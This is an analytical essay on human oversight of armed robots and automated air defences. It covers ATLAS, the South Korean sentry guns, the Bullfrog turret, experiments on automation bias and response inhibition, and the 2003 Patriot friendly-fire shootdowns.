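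The Army then reworded the document to stress that Directive 3000.09 still applied. If an uncrewed vehicle loses communications, the passage Thubron quotes from the directive bars its semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. An Army official told Defense One, a defence news site, that upgrades to ATLAS didn't mean "we're putting the machine in a position to kill anybody".

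The rewording explained what the Army was permitted to do but described no physical feature of ATLAS. The rule it quoted is about selecting targets, so the rule would allow software to fire at a target that a person had selected earlier.

Later in 2019, Breaking Defense reported that ATLAS would aim the cannon but would have no physical connection to the trigger mechanism. If the Army built it that way, ATLAS could not fire on its own, whatever its software did.

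The same article shows that this was provisional. Jette had ordered an experimental "automated turret" using ATLAS, with live firing planned for June 2020. He had called it a "fully autonomous turret" in a talk the week before. Breaking Defense also noted that his idea of clearing a whole platoon of robots to fire would need an automated trigger, which ATLAS lacked.

Sceptics argued that the Army could easily modify ATLAS to bypass human control. The article doesn't establish how easy that would be, but Jette's remarks support part of their case, because he was the official in charge and was already considering a use that required the missing connection. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, thought the experiment was the right way to find out whether the algorithms could be trusted before anyone decided which tasks to give them.

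Under Jette's plan, engineers would first make the system as fast as possible, then test it and add safety features and human controls before connecting it to a weapon, even an unloaded one. He promised a search of "every piece of code" for unexpected behaviour. This order of work keeps an unfinished system away from a live gun, but it also means that the first design choices are made for speed and the human controls have to fit around them.

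### Two South Korean sentry guns

Accounts of South Korea's SGR-A1, built by Samsung, disagree on whether the gun was unable to fire alone or just not permitted to. Connector Supplier reports that it had an automatic mode, which its users left off. SIPRI reports that it could only alert an operator, who then took control.

The procedure is much the same in both accounts. The gun detects a person. An operator then speaks to them through the gun's audio equipment, gives a warning, watches the response and decides whether to fire. SIPRI adds that each gun reportedly needed at least an operator and a commander, and could reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender. None of this shows whether an unused automatic mode existed. SIPRI's survey is the more careful source, but SIPRI also writes "reportedly", and the gun had been retired by 2017. Someone would need the design documents or one of the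 guns to settle the matter.

Even the guns' location is disputed. SIPRI states that South Korea never deployed either of its sentry guns in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. Yet one of SIPRI's sources is a 2010 article in Stars and Stripes, an American military newspaper, headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ".

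More is known about the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean firm DODAAM. SIPRI's account draws largely on a 2015 BBC report by the journalist Simon Parkin. DODAAM originally designed the gun to detect targets, give a spoken warning and fire, all by itself. Prospective customers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the firm revised it to offer three modes. In one, the operator must enter a password to unlock firing and then give a manual input that permits the gun to shoot. In the other two, the gun can fire by itself, with or without a person supervising.

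DODAAM said that all its customers at the time had chosen the mode with the password. The Super aEgis II could still fire on its own, because the company had kept the modes that allowed it, but the customers' settings did not permit this. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the gun as using computer vision to detect and fire at people autonomously at up to 3 kilometres. This is consistent with SIPRI's account, since IEEE Spectrum describes what the gun can do and SIPRI describes how customers set it. The 3-kilometre firing range may be a mistake, though, because SIPRI gives that distance as the range at which the gun can detect and lock on to a person in daylight.

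The password keeps unauthorised people from unlocking the gun, but it doesn't help establish whether a target is a soldier or a farmer. SIPRI notes that these guns, which rely chiefly on heat and movement, can't distinguish the two. If the operator enters the password once at the start of a shift, the manual input is the only human action between a detection and a shot. The published accounts don't make clear whether the gun needs that input for every shot or once for a series, so the label "human in the loop" doesn't establish which row of the table above applies.

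The safeguards on the Super aEgis II came from its buyers. Adam Robertson, Fortem's chief technology officer, likewise told Undark that "without exception, our customers want a human in that loop". Such commercial pressure can work faster than a treaty, but it lasts only as long as customers want human control. A maker that has kept the other modes can quickly supply a customer who doesn't.

### Bullfrog's "software protections"

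Bullfrog's maker, Allen Control Systems, has described the turret's autonomy in ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2024 it announced that Bullfrog was the only counter-drone system in the Pentagon that could autonomously carry out the whole sequence, including "defeat", according to Defense and Munitions' *Allen Control Systems successfully demonstrates Bullfrog counter-drone robotic gun system*. In March 2025, Mathews's *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* described a turret that aims at a drone "so a human can press a button". The company told her that a UN resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect it because it was automating the aiming while people stayed in full control.

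Other descriptions suggest more autonomy. The company said that Bullfrog had "autonomously identified and neutralized" seven drones in an Army exercise in California, according to Defense and Munitions. An Army captain adjudicated each one, which probably means she confirmed the kills rather than approved the shots. Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* calls the turret "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop". Defence Blog's *Bullfrog counter-drone turrets headed to South Korea and UAE* gives the company's description of a turret that works without "continuous direct operator control".

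Steve Simoni, the firm's co-founder, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that an operator would normally use a joystick to aim and fire a remote-controlled weapon, and that on Bullfrog "that can be done autonomously". This is also unclear, because "that" could mean the aiming alone or both the aiming and the firing.

All these statements could be true if the turret can fire by itself but its users normally run it with a person's approval. In a clarification reported by TechSpot, the company credited "robust software protections" with preventing fully autonomous attacks on "designated targets". Those protections would be needed only if the rest of the machine allowed such attacks, so Bullfrog appears to be able to fire alone but restricted by its software. The turret may also have a hardware interlock, but the company didn't mention one.

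The phrase "designated targets" is also ambiguous. It could mean targets that an operator has marked, in which case the software requires a further human step before firing at any of them. It could also mean categories listed for special protection, such as people, in which case the turret might still fire at drones by itself.

The second reading would have a serious weakness, because it would protect people only if the software classified targets correctly. If a turret marked a small crewed aeroplane as a drone, the kind of error Lenhard and colleagues found, the rule would not apply because the software would have recorded no person. If every target required approval, someone would still have a chance to notice the error.

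Geekweek's Polish report *Armia USA wdraża Bullfrog M240. AI przejmuje kontrolę nad polem walki* notes that nobody had confirmed or denied that current versions have limits that stop them recognising people as potential targets. In its clarification, the company does not claim that they have such limits.

Outsiders can't tell from the public contracts, photographs and video whether the safeguards work, who can change them, or whether South Korea and the Emirates receive the same software as the Marines. Military buyers can inspect the turret and demand tests, but they have published no findings on its safeguards.

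"The future is Skynet, basically," Simoni told a reporter, referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and he said he wanted to supply it, according to TimesLIVE's *I’m a warlord now, bitch!* (2025). He was joking around, and the remark is no evidence of what the present turret can do. But it is a reason for a buyer to have the requirement for human approval written into the contract and built into the hardware, rather than rely on a setting the maker controls.

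## How reliably people judge a target the machine has marked

An interlock that waits for the operator's approval prevents a mistaken shot only if the operator notices the mistake. The operator is in effect a second detector, checking what the recogniser has marked, and can make the same two kinds of error as the software. Approving a mark on something that isn't a target is a false approval, and rejecting a mark on a real target is a miss.

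### What a careful check achieves

In the invented example used earlier, 10 of the 1,000 objects a robot sees in a day are real targets, and on average 49.5 of the recogniser's 59 marks are wrong. An operator who carefully examines every mark, rejects 90% of the wrong ones and approves 90% of the right ones would approve about 5 wrong marks and 8.6 right ones. About 63% of the approvals would then be right, compared with 16% of the original marks. Cutting the recogniser's false-alarm rate to a tenth had about the same effect.

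Suppose the operator accepts half of the machine's marks without checking them and checks the rest as carefully as before. The operator then accepts about 25 wrong marks unchecked and misses another 2.5 when checking, for a total of about 27.

| What the operator does | Right marks approved, out of 9.5 | Wrong marks approved, out of 49.5 | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every mark | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
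| Accepts half unchecked and checks half | 9.0 | 27.2 | 25% |
| Checks every mark | 8.6 | 5.0 | 63% |
| Dismisses half unchecked and checks half | 4.3 | 2.5 | 63% |

An operator who accepts half the marks unchecked approves, on average, about half a real target more a day and makes 22 more false approvals. An operator who distrusts the machine and dismisses half its marks makes the fewest false approvals in the table but misses more than half of the real targets. None of these operators finds a target that the recogniser failed to mark, because they look only at marks.

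### Why the person and the machine make the same mistakes

The figure of 5 false approvals comes from multiplying two error rates. The recogniser marks 5% of the 990 non-targets and the operator approves 10% of those, so 0.5%, or about 5, get past both. The 10% must be the operator's error rate on the objects the recogniser wrongly marked. It equals the operator's ordinary error rate only if the two are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to misjudge an object when the recogniser has misjudged it.

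A man with a pipe on his shoulder, or a tractor half hidden by a hedge, can fool both a person and a recogniser because the picture shows too little. Suppose an operator working without software would mistake 99 of the 990 non-targets for targets. If the recogniser's 49.5 wrong marks fell on non-targets at random, about 5 would land on those 99 objects. If half of the wrong marks landed on them, the operator would approve about 25, even after checking every mark and giving the machine no special trust.

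The operator also sees the machine's answer before forming their own. A box labelled "drone" prompts the operator to look for features that fit a drone, and a blurred shape in a thermal image usually has some. So a person looking at the same labelled picture is far from an independent check. Someone who has just heard on the radio that a friendly patrol is using the road in the picture is a much better check, because the radio report contains information the camera didn't record.

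People may also learn a machine's errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified pictures with help from a biased AI and then without it. They kept making the AI's errors, and the number of errors didn't fall as the unaided trials went on. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous pictures. The paper suggests they had learned a new way of classifying from the AI. If gun operators learn the same way, months of work with a recogniser that mistakes tractors for armoured cars could leave them worse at telling the two apart.

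People sometimes mistake bystanders for enemies, as a recogniser does in a false alarm, even before the machine has marked anyone. According to Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024), Scott Danielson and colleagues found that people tend to assume an unidentified person in a war zone is an enemy combatant. Someone who makes that assumption is a poor check on software that has marked a bystander. Expecting to see an enemy has a similar effect, and *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* argues that soldiers need training against it, particularly for long operations under stress. A mark on the screen presumably strengthens that expectation.

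### Random advice about whether to kill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested it using worthless advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*.

The researchers told participants that they were supervising a military drone, and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with the participant's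 first answer in half of the rounds, whether or not that answer was right.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates gave correct first answers 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In the second experiment, 423 American adults online reversed 67% of the answers the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. In both experiments, participants changed their decision about the missile about as often as they changed their identification.

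Following the robot's advice greatly reduced participants' accuracy because the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct participant. Participants were right 72% of the time, so a robot that disagreed at random would be wrong in about 72% of its disagreements.

But the participants had no way to discover this, because they couldn't look at the symbol again and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. Someone in that position should switch if the adviser is right more often than they are. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so they may have reasoned soundly from a badly wrong estimate of the robot. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but this evidently didn't lower their estimate enough. A gun operator can usually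 look at the target again, unless the only picture is a small cropped still.

Participants in the first experiment who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident afterwards than before, at just under 50 out of 100. They changed their identification, and usually their decision about the missile, while still unsure. An operator's approval therefore doesn't show that they were convinced.

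The robot's manner made little difference. A lifelike humanoid with facial expressions persuaded online participants to reverse 68% of the answers it disagreed with, and a machine that gave its verdict in a text box persuaded them to reverse 65%. Gun displays look much more like the text box, so their plainness may not do much to protect operators from being swayed. Participants resisted more when they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians, so they were harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire.

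### Friend or enemy aircraft, in nine countries and at West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to real identification and surveyed far more people, with 9,000 adults from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to tell from features such as the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

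After giving an answer, participants usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher 58% and 67% that Holbrook and colleagues found, because the percentages measure different things. Random advice on a question with two answers agrees with the participant half the time, and people have little reason to change an answer the adviser has just confirmed. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, participants changed their answer in roughly 46% of disagreements, which is not very far from what Holbrook and colleagues found.

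Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know who changes their answers. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at about 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may make an operator more suggestible than none. The differences are modest, and switching isn't necessarily an error, since the advice was right as often as it was wrong.

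Most participants also weren't good at the task. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, barely better than tossing a coin. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice. When an AI advised them, those who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answers less often (18%) than those who had got none right (over 25%).

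In the most useful recent study, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated this experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy that trains army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. To isolate automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could use a guide to check the right answer.

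When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. The gap is large, but both figures must understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, because they include rounds in which the person was already wrong. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when their adviser had extensive testing, while testing made almost no difference to the comparison group.

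If an operator accepted wrong marks among the 59 at the same rates as these groups, they would accept about 4 at 8% and about 9 at 18%. The comparison is loose because the operator of a gun sees the mark first, whereas all these participants had committed to an answer before receiving any advice.

It's less clear why the cadets did better. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly when practising, against 52% for the comparison group, but they still did better after the researchers controlled for this and for knowledge of AI. West Point teaches its students about AI and its limits, which may have helped. But people who choose a military academy differ from other students, and the cadets had more reason to take an identification task seriously. The comparison group also answered in 2022, before ChatGPT had made people familiar with confident machine errors. The experiment can't separate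 these explanations, as Kahn and colleagues partly acknowledge.

### Better software, less checking

People tend to check a machine less when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Yeh and Wickens found something similar with partly reliable target cues.

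This can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose engineers cut the recogniser's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, so that it now makes about 14 marks a day, of which 5 are wrong. An operator who still checked every mark would approve half a wrong mark a day on average. But if the operator comes to trust the new recogniser and accepts nine marks in ten unchecked, 4.5 wrong marks get through. The careful operator approved 5 with the old recogniser. The engineers have removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, and the number of wrong things the gun may fire at has hardly changed. (The nine in ten is invented. Nobody has published such a figure for a weapon.)

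An army that tests only the recogniser would record a tenfold improvement. To find out what the gun will shoot at, it has to test the recogniser and operator together, after the operator has had time to get used to the software.

### When the machine is right and the person isn't

Machine advice can also correct people's mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly in practice and then changed an answer on an AI's advice. Only about half of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. The latter group was thus fairly good at telling useful advice from useless advice, despite being weak at the task.

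In the 59-mark example, the operator who accepts half of the machine's marks unchecked makes 27 false approvals. An unaided operator who wrongly approves 10% of non-targets would make 99 among the 990, even if they could examine 1,000 objects a day with the same care. A person with the machine may therefore make fewer mistakes than a person alone, even when automation bias is severe, provided that the recogniser is as good as in the example and the person's errors don't overlap too much with the recogniser's.

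Some identification aids give soldiers information they can't see for themselves. A device on the rifle sends out a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply is strong evidence that the person is a friend. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that the person is an enemy, because a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either. A soldier who treats it as proof of an enemy could shoot one of them by mistake.

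*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested an identification system of this general kind in live firing. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The system was right either every time or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the system's reliability significantly affected the results. Although 60% reliability is a harsh test, a recogniser can be less reliable than that in an unfamiliar place.

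Trusting a correct machine too little can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. If a gun lets operators fire at unmarked objects, they can make the same error by overruling a recogniser that has correctly classified an object as not a target.

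It is unclear how common such distrust is. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of all rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and had an AI adviser in 44% of them, which comes to about 519 rounds. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include almost every round with AI advice, even those in which the AI only confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 45% is probably mostly agreement, and the true rate of distrust could be far lower.

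Clearer evidence of distrust comes from *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical dilemmas in military settings. It quotes participants who questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, including one who wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some found the robot's information useful but not its advice. None wrote that they followed the advice blindly, and those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons.

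That result seems to contradict what Holbrook and colleagues found, but both can be right. People may well doubt a machine's view of whether an attack is justified but accept its view of what is in a photograph. They also may not know what has influenced them. Someone who changes an answer because a machine disagreed can usually find another reason afterwards, so written explanations are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers. When a gun display labels people as threats, its user may not separate the judgement of what is in view from the judgement of whether an attack is justified.

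### Failing to notice after hours of watching

Operators can also make mistakes because they stop paying attention, even if they don't believe the machine. Vigilance is the ability to keep looking for something that rarely appears. Radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals the longer they watched, and laboratory tests since then have usually found that vigilance declines within the first half hour.

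If the robot in the example runs all day, it makes 59 marks, or one every 24 minutes on average. An operator on an eight-hour shift sees about 20 marks, of which three are real targets, and does nothing between them but watch a hillside.

Automatic detection partly solves the problem of drifting attention, because software monitors continuously and an alarm can alert a distracted operator. But an operator who relies on alarms may fail to act when the machine gives none. Researchers call this an error of omission, and they call following a wrong suggestion an error of commission. Omissions can also occur when a target is marked. If two tracks swap, or a child walks up to a marked vehicle, the software may give no sign of it, and only an operator who is still watching will notice.

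None of the experiments on advice described above tests how well people judge targets hours into a quiet shift. Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions and Horowitz and Kahn's made ten, with something to judge every few seconds. Kahn and colleagues, whose cadets did well, point out that their design couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

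### Pressing before one can stop

A person may know that a target is a friend and shoot anyway, because the finger moves before the decision to hold fire can stop it. Psychologists use the term "response inhibition" for the ability to stop an action already under way. Stopping is hardest when someone has just done the same thing many times in a row.

Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, studied this with infrared guns and real people as targets. In the first experiment, seven students with little or no firearms experience moved through the rooms and corridors on one floor of a building. In nine places they met a research assistant who pointed a gun at them. Assistants wearing hats were enemies and the rest were friends. Each student went round the floor four times in each of three conditions, in which enemies made up 11%, 50%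 or 89% of the people they met.

Students shot 3.6% of the friends they met when 11% of the targets were enemies, 4.8% when half were, and 23.5% when 89% were. Each student met only about four friends in that last condition, so the 23.5% comes from six or seven shots in total, which would be thin evidence on its own.

The second experiment was better controlled. Thirteen students stood in a hallway and aimed at a doorway about six metres away. Every four seconds the same assistant stepped into it for a second and a half, wearing a balaclava and a baseball cap. A cap facing forwards meant a friend, and a cap facing backwards meant an enemy. The assistant appeared 180 times in each condition, and this time each student met about 20 friends even when enemies were common.

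| Share of enemies | Friends shot | Enemies not shot | Average time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.25 seconds |
| 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% | 1.11 seconds |

Students who fired faster also tended to shoot more friendly targets. No machine advised them, and the caps were equally easy to read in both conditions, so neither automation bias nor poor image quality can explain the difference.

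Boredom is another possible explanation. The laboratory test on which this experiment is based was designed to measure wandering attention, and some psychologists still interpret errors on it that way. Wilson and colleagues argue instead that people fail to stop their hand. In the first experiment, students reported being more focused when enemies were common, the opposite of what wandering attention would predict. The link between speed and error also fits a habit of firing that has become too quick to interrupt. Wandering attention and habitual firing can occur together, but a rest break that helps someone whose attention has drifted may do little for someone who is alert and fast.

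Training experiments support the idea that inhibition matters. Labroots' *training can keep cops from trigger errors* describes a study in which 88 young adults played a Nintendo Wii shooting game where they had to shoot armed people and spare unarmed civilians. Training them to hold back a response reduced simulated civilian casualties, which suggests that poor inhibition contributes to shooting civilians and isn't just correlated with it.

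With a gun that has a recogniser, the danger comes when nearly all the marks are right. On a range full of tanks, where 95% of the marks in the earlier example were right, an operator who approves one mark after another is in much the same position as the student in the hallway. On the quiet road, where five marks in six are wrong, the operator gets used to refusing, and the greater risk is that they refuse a real target too. The design of the button also matters, because an operator who has to study a still picture and then arm a weapon has time to stop, while one who taps a key for each drone in a swarm may not.

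### From students to trained crews

Most of this evidence comes from untrained people, and a good crew should do better. Its members know what their own vehicles look like and where their own side is, and they have rules about when they may fire and usually someone to ask. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedure, and call for tests with military and police personnel. The West Point results are a reason to expect that such people would be harder to mislead, but the cadets were also students, and they were taking a 12-minute survey for course credit rather than operating a weapon.

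Other differences could make crews less reliable than the participants in these experiments. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* lists stress, lack of sleep, strong emotion and poor awareness of the situation among the main contributors to past friendly-fire incidents, and a short laboratory session involves little of any of them. A crew may also have worked with its system for months and seen it be right hundreds of times, while the participants were introduced to their adviser minutes before. Army procedure can also call for trusting the machine, as it did for the American Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

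The percentages from these experiments therefore don't transfer to armed robots. The 8% and the 67% both depend on how hard the pictures were, how often the advice was wrong and whether people could look again. The conditions that make errors more common are more likely to carry over. People deferred to the machine more when they were unsure of their own answer and when they thought the machine was capable, and they shot more of their own side when nearly everyone they met was an enemy. The first two conditions both hold for soldiers who have a small thermal image and a recogniser that has been right all week.

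## Short decision times, delayed video and lost links

In the aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each picture. An operator defending a base against drones may have less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software first marks a drone at 600 metres, the drone flies straight in at 25 metres a second, and the gun has to engage it by the time it is 200 metres away. The drone takes 16 seconds to cover the 400 metres in between. If the software takes 5 seconds to recognise the drone and build a steady track, the operator has 11 seconds left. If three drones arrive together, the operator has under 4 seconds for each.

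| What changes | Seconds left for the operator |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 |
| The software takes 2.5 seconds instead of 5 | 13.5 |
| The first mark comes at 1,000 metres | 27 |
| The drone flies at 50 metres a second | 3 |
| Three drones arrive together | 3.7 for each |

Spotting the drone sooner helps far more than speeding up the software, which can save at most the 5 seconds the software takes. But a drone at 1,000 metres covers fewer pixels, so the operator may spend much of the extra time looking at a speck. Turning the gun and dealing with false alarms also take time. If the operator spends 3 seconds dismissing a bird, 8 seconds are left for the drone. Approving fire on all three drones together saves button presses, but the operator still has to look at three objects.

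Bode and Watts (2021) surveyed air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and found that several short-range ones already in service, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. They doubt that anyone can deliberate about a particular shot in that time and abort it if necessary. A person can probably do little more than decide beforehand whether to switch on automatic mode.

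Ground targets are mostly slower. A truck driving at 10 metres a second towards a post 2 kilometres away needs more than three minutes to get there, and a parked truck leaves even more time. The operator can use that time to watch the truck, ask about it on the radio or send another robot for a closer look. Some ground targets leave less time, such as a soldier about to fire an anti-tank rocket. But when an army asks for vehicles that engage ground targets three times faster, as the US Army did for ATLAS, the short decision time is often the army's own choice. An uncrewed robot can also wait when a crewed tank can't, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots first, unless the robot is protecting people nearby.

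### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence missile system is the best-documented case of crews supervising automated identification under time pressure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air. Its software classifies them as aircraft or kinds of missile, mainly by how they fly, and shows the crew a symbol for each. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, in later years for the US Army. He argues that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

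The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The pilot had just begun his descent when the Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed it heading straight for them. They sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply, but received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

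The software had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too broad. A descending Tornado fitted them because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot could also have checked a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

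The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been very dangerous if the missile had been real, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It was also hard for them to consult someone with a wider view, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from other units' data, not that the machine chose its own targets.

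This Patriot crew had about a minute to exercise a veto, several times what the drone operator has in the example above. Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds, which may be true of other engagements. More time alone would not have let the crew find out whose aircraft it was. They needed a working data link, the missing codes or a reason to doubt the symbol.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. The launchers were on standby on 2 April when two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had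 forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. The shooting destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

Accounts of this second case differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, which says that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile". That sounds like an intention to fire. The summary doesn't explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the software had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Ten years later he wrote instead that radar interference had created a false track and that the interceptor, finding no missile there, homed in on the F/A-18 with its own seeker. If so, neither a person nor the Patriot's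 software had marked that aircraft as a target.

### What the inquiries found

The official findings on the crews were lenient. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado shootdown, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18. Hawley adds that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

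The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and judged the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles but poorly matched to the conditions. The system's largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas crews faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

This is the base-rate problem again. The American Patriots made only 11 engagements, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Measured against 41,000 flights, the same two wrong shots come to about one in 20,000, which sounds excellent. Someone who saw only the rate per flight could not have inferred the rate per engagement.

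The Army had plenty of warning about the Patriot's faults. A briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that the system had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises. Operational tests had also revealed misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this knowledge never reached operator training. After the 1991 Gulf War, confidence in the automatic mode was so high that the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews. Bode and Watts, citing the analyst Paul Scharre, report that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. The Army's own board criticised training by "rote drills" and called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

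Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to think that nobody can do this work reliably, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

The remedies also had drawbacks. The Army's briefing advised running Patriots manually, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction's effect was never tested. The Army also taught crews to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 Hawley reported that similar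 errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### What carries over to armed robots

The operator of a gun turret usually sees a picture of the object, which is an advantage over the symbol a Patriot crew saw. Bode and Watts quote the maker of the Crotale air-defence missile as saying that radar shows that something is there but not what it is, whereas an infrared camera can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. The maker has a commercial interest in praising its own camera, and the picture helps only if the object appears large enough in it and the operator has time to look.

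The software also differs. Bode and Watts describe the Patriot's algorithm as trained on a data set, but the British inquiry describes criteria programmed by people. A modern recogniser learns from examples and fails in other ways, so the Patriot's error rate can't be used to estimate Bullfrog's. Patriot crews could also query an aircraft's transponder, whereas someone deciding whether a man with a rifle is a farmer has no such signal to check.

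The crews' working conditions are more applicable to armed robots. A turret beside a busy airfield would also face many friendly aircraft for each attacker. Its operator might not have heard about the recogniser's known weaknesses, and might have lost contact with whoever knew which aircraft were due. The order to bring the launchers to ready is a warning for designers of controls, because the same command can prepare a weapon in one mode and fire it in another.

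Twenty-one years later, in December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg similarly mistook two American jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles, Task & Purpose reports. The ship shot down one jet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy relieved the ship's captain the following month. The Houthis had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the months before the incident, so the ship's crew had good reason to expect another.

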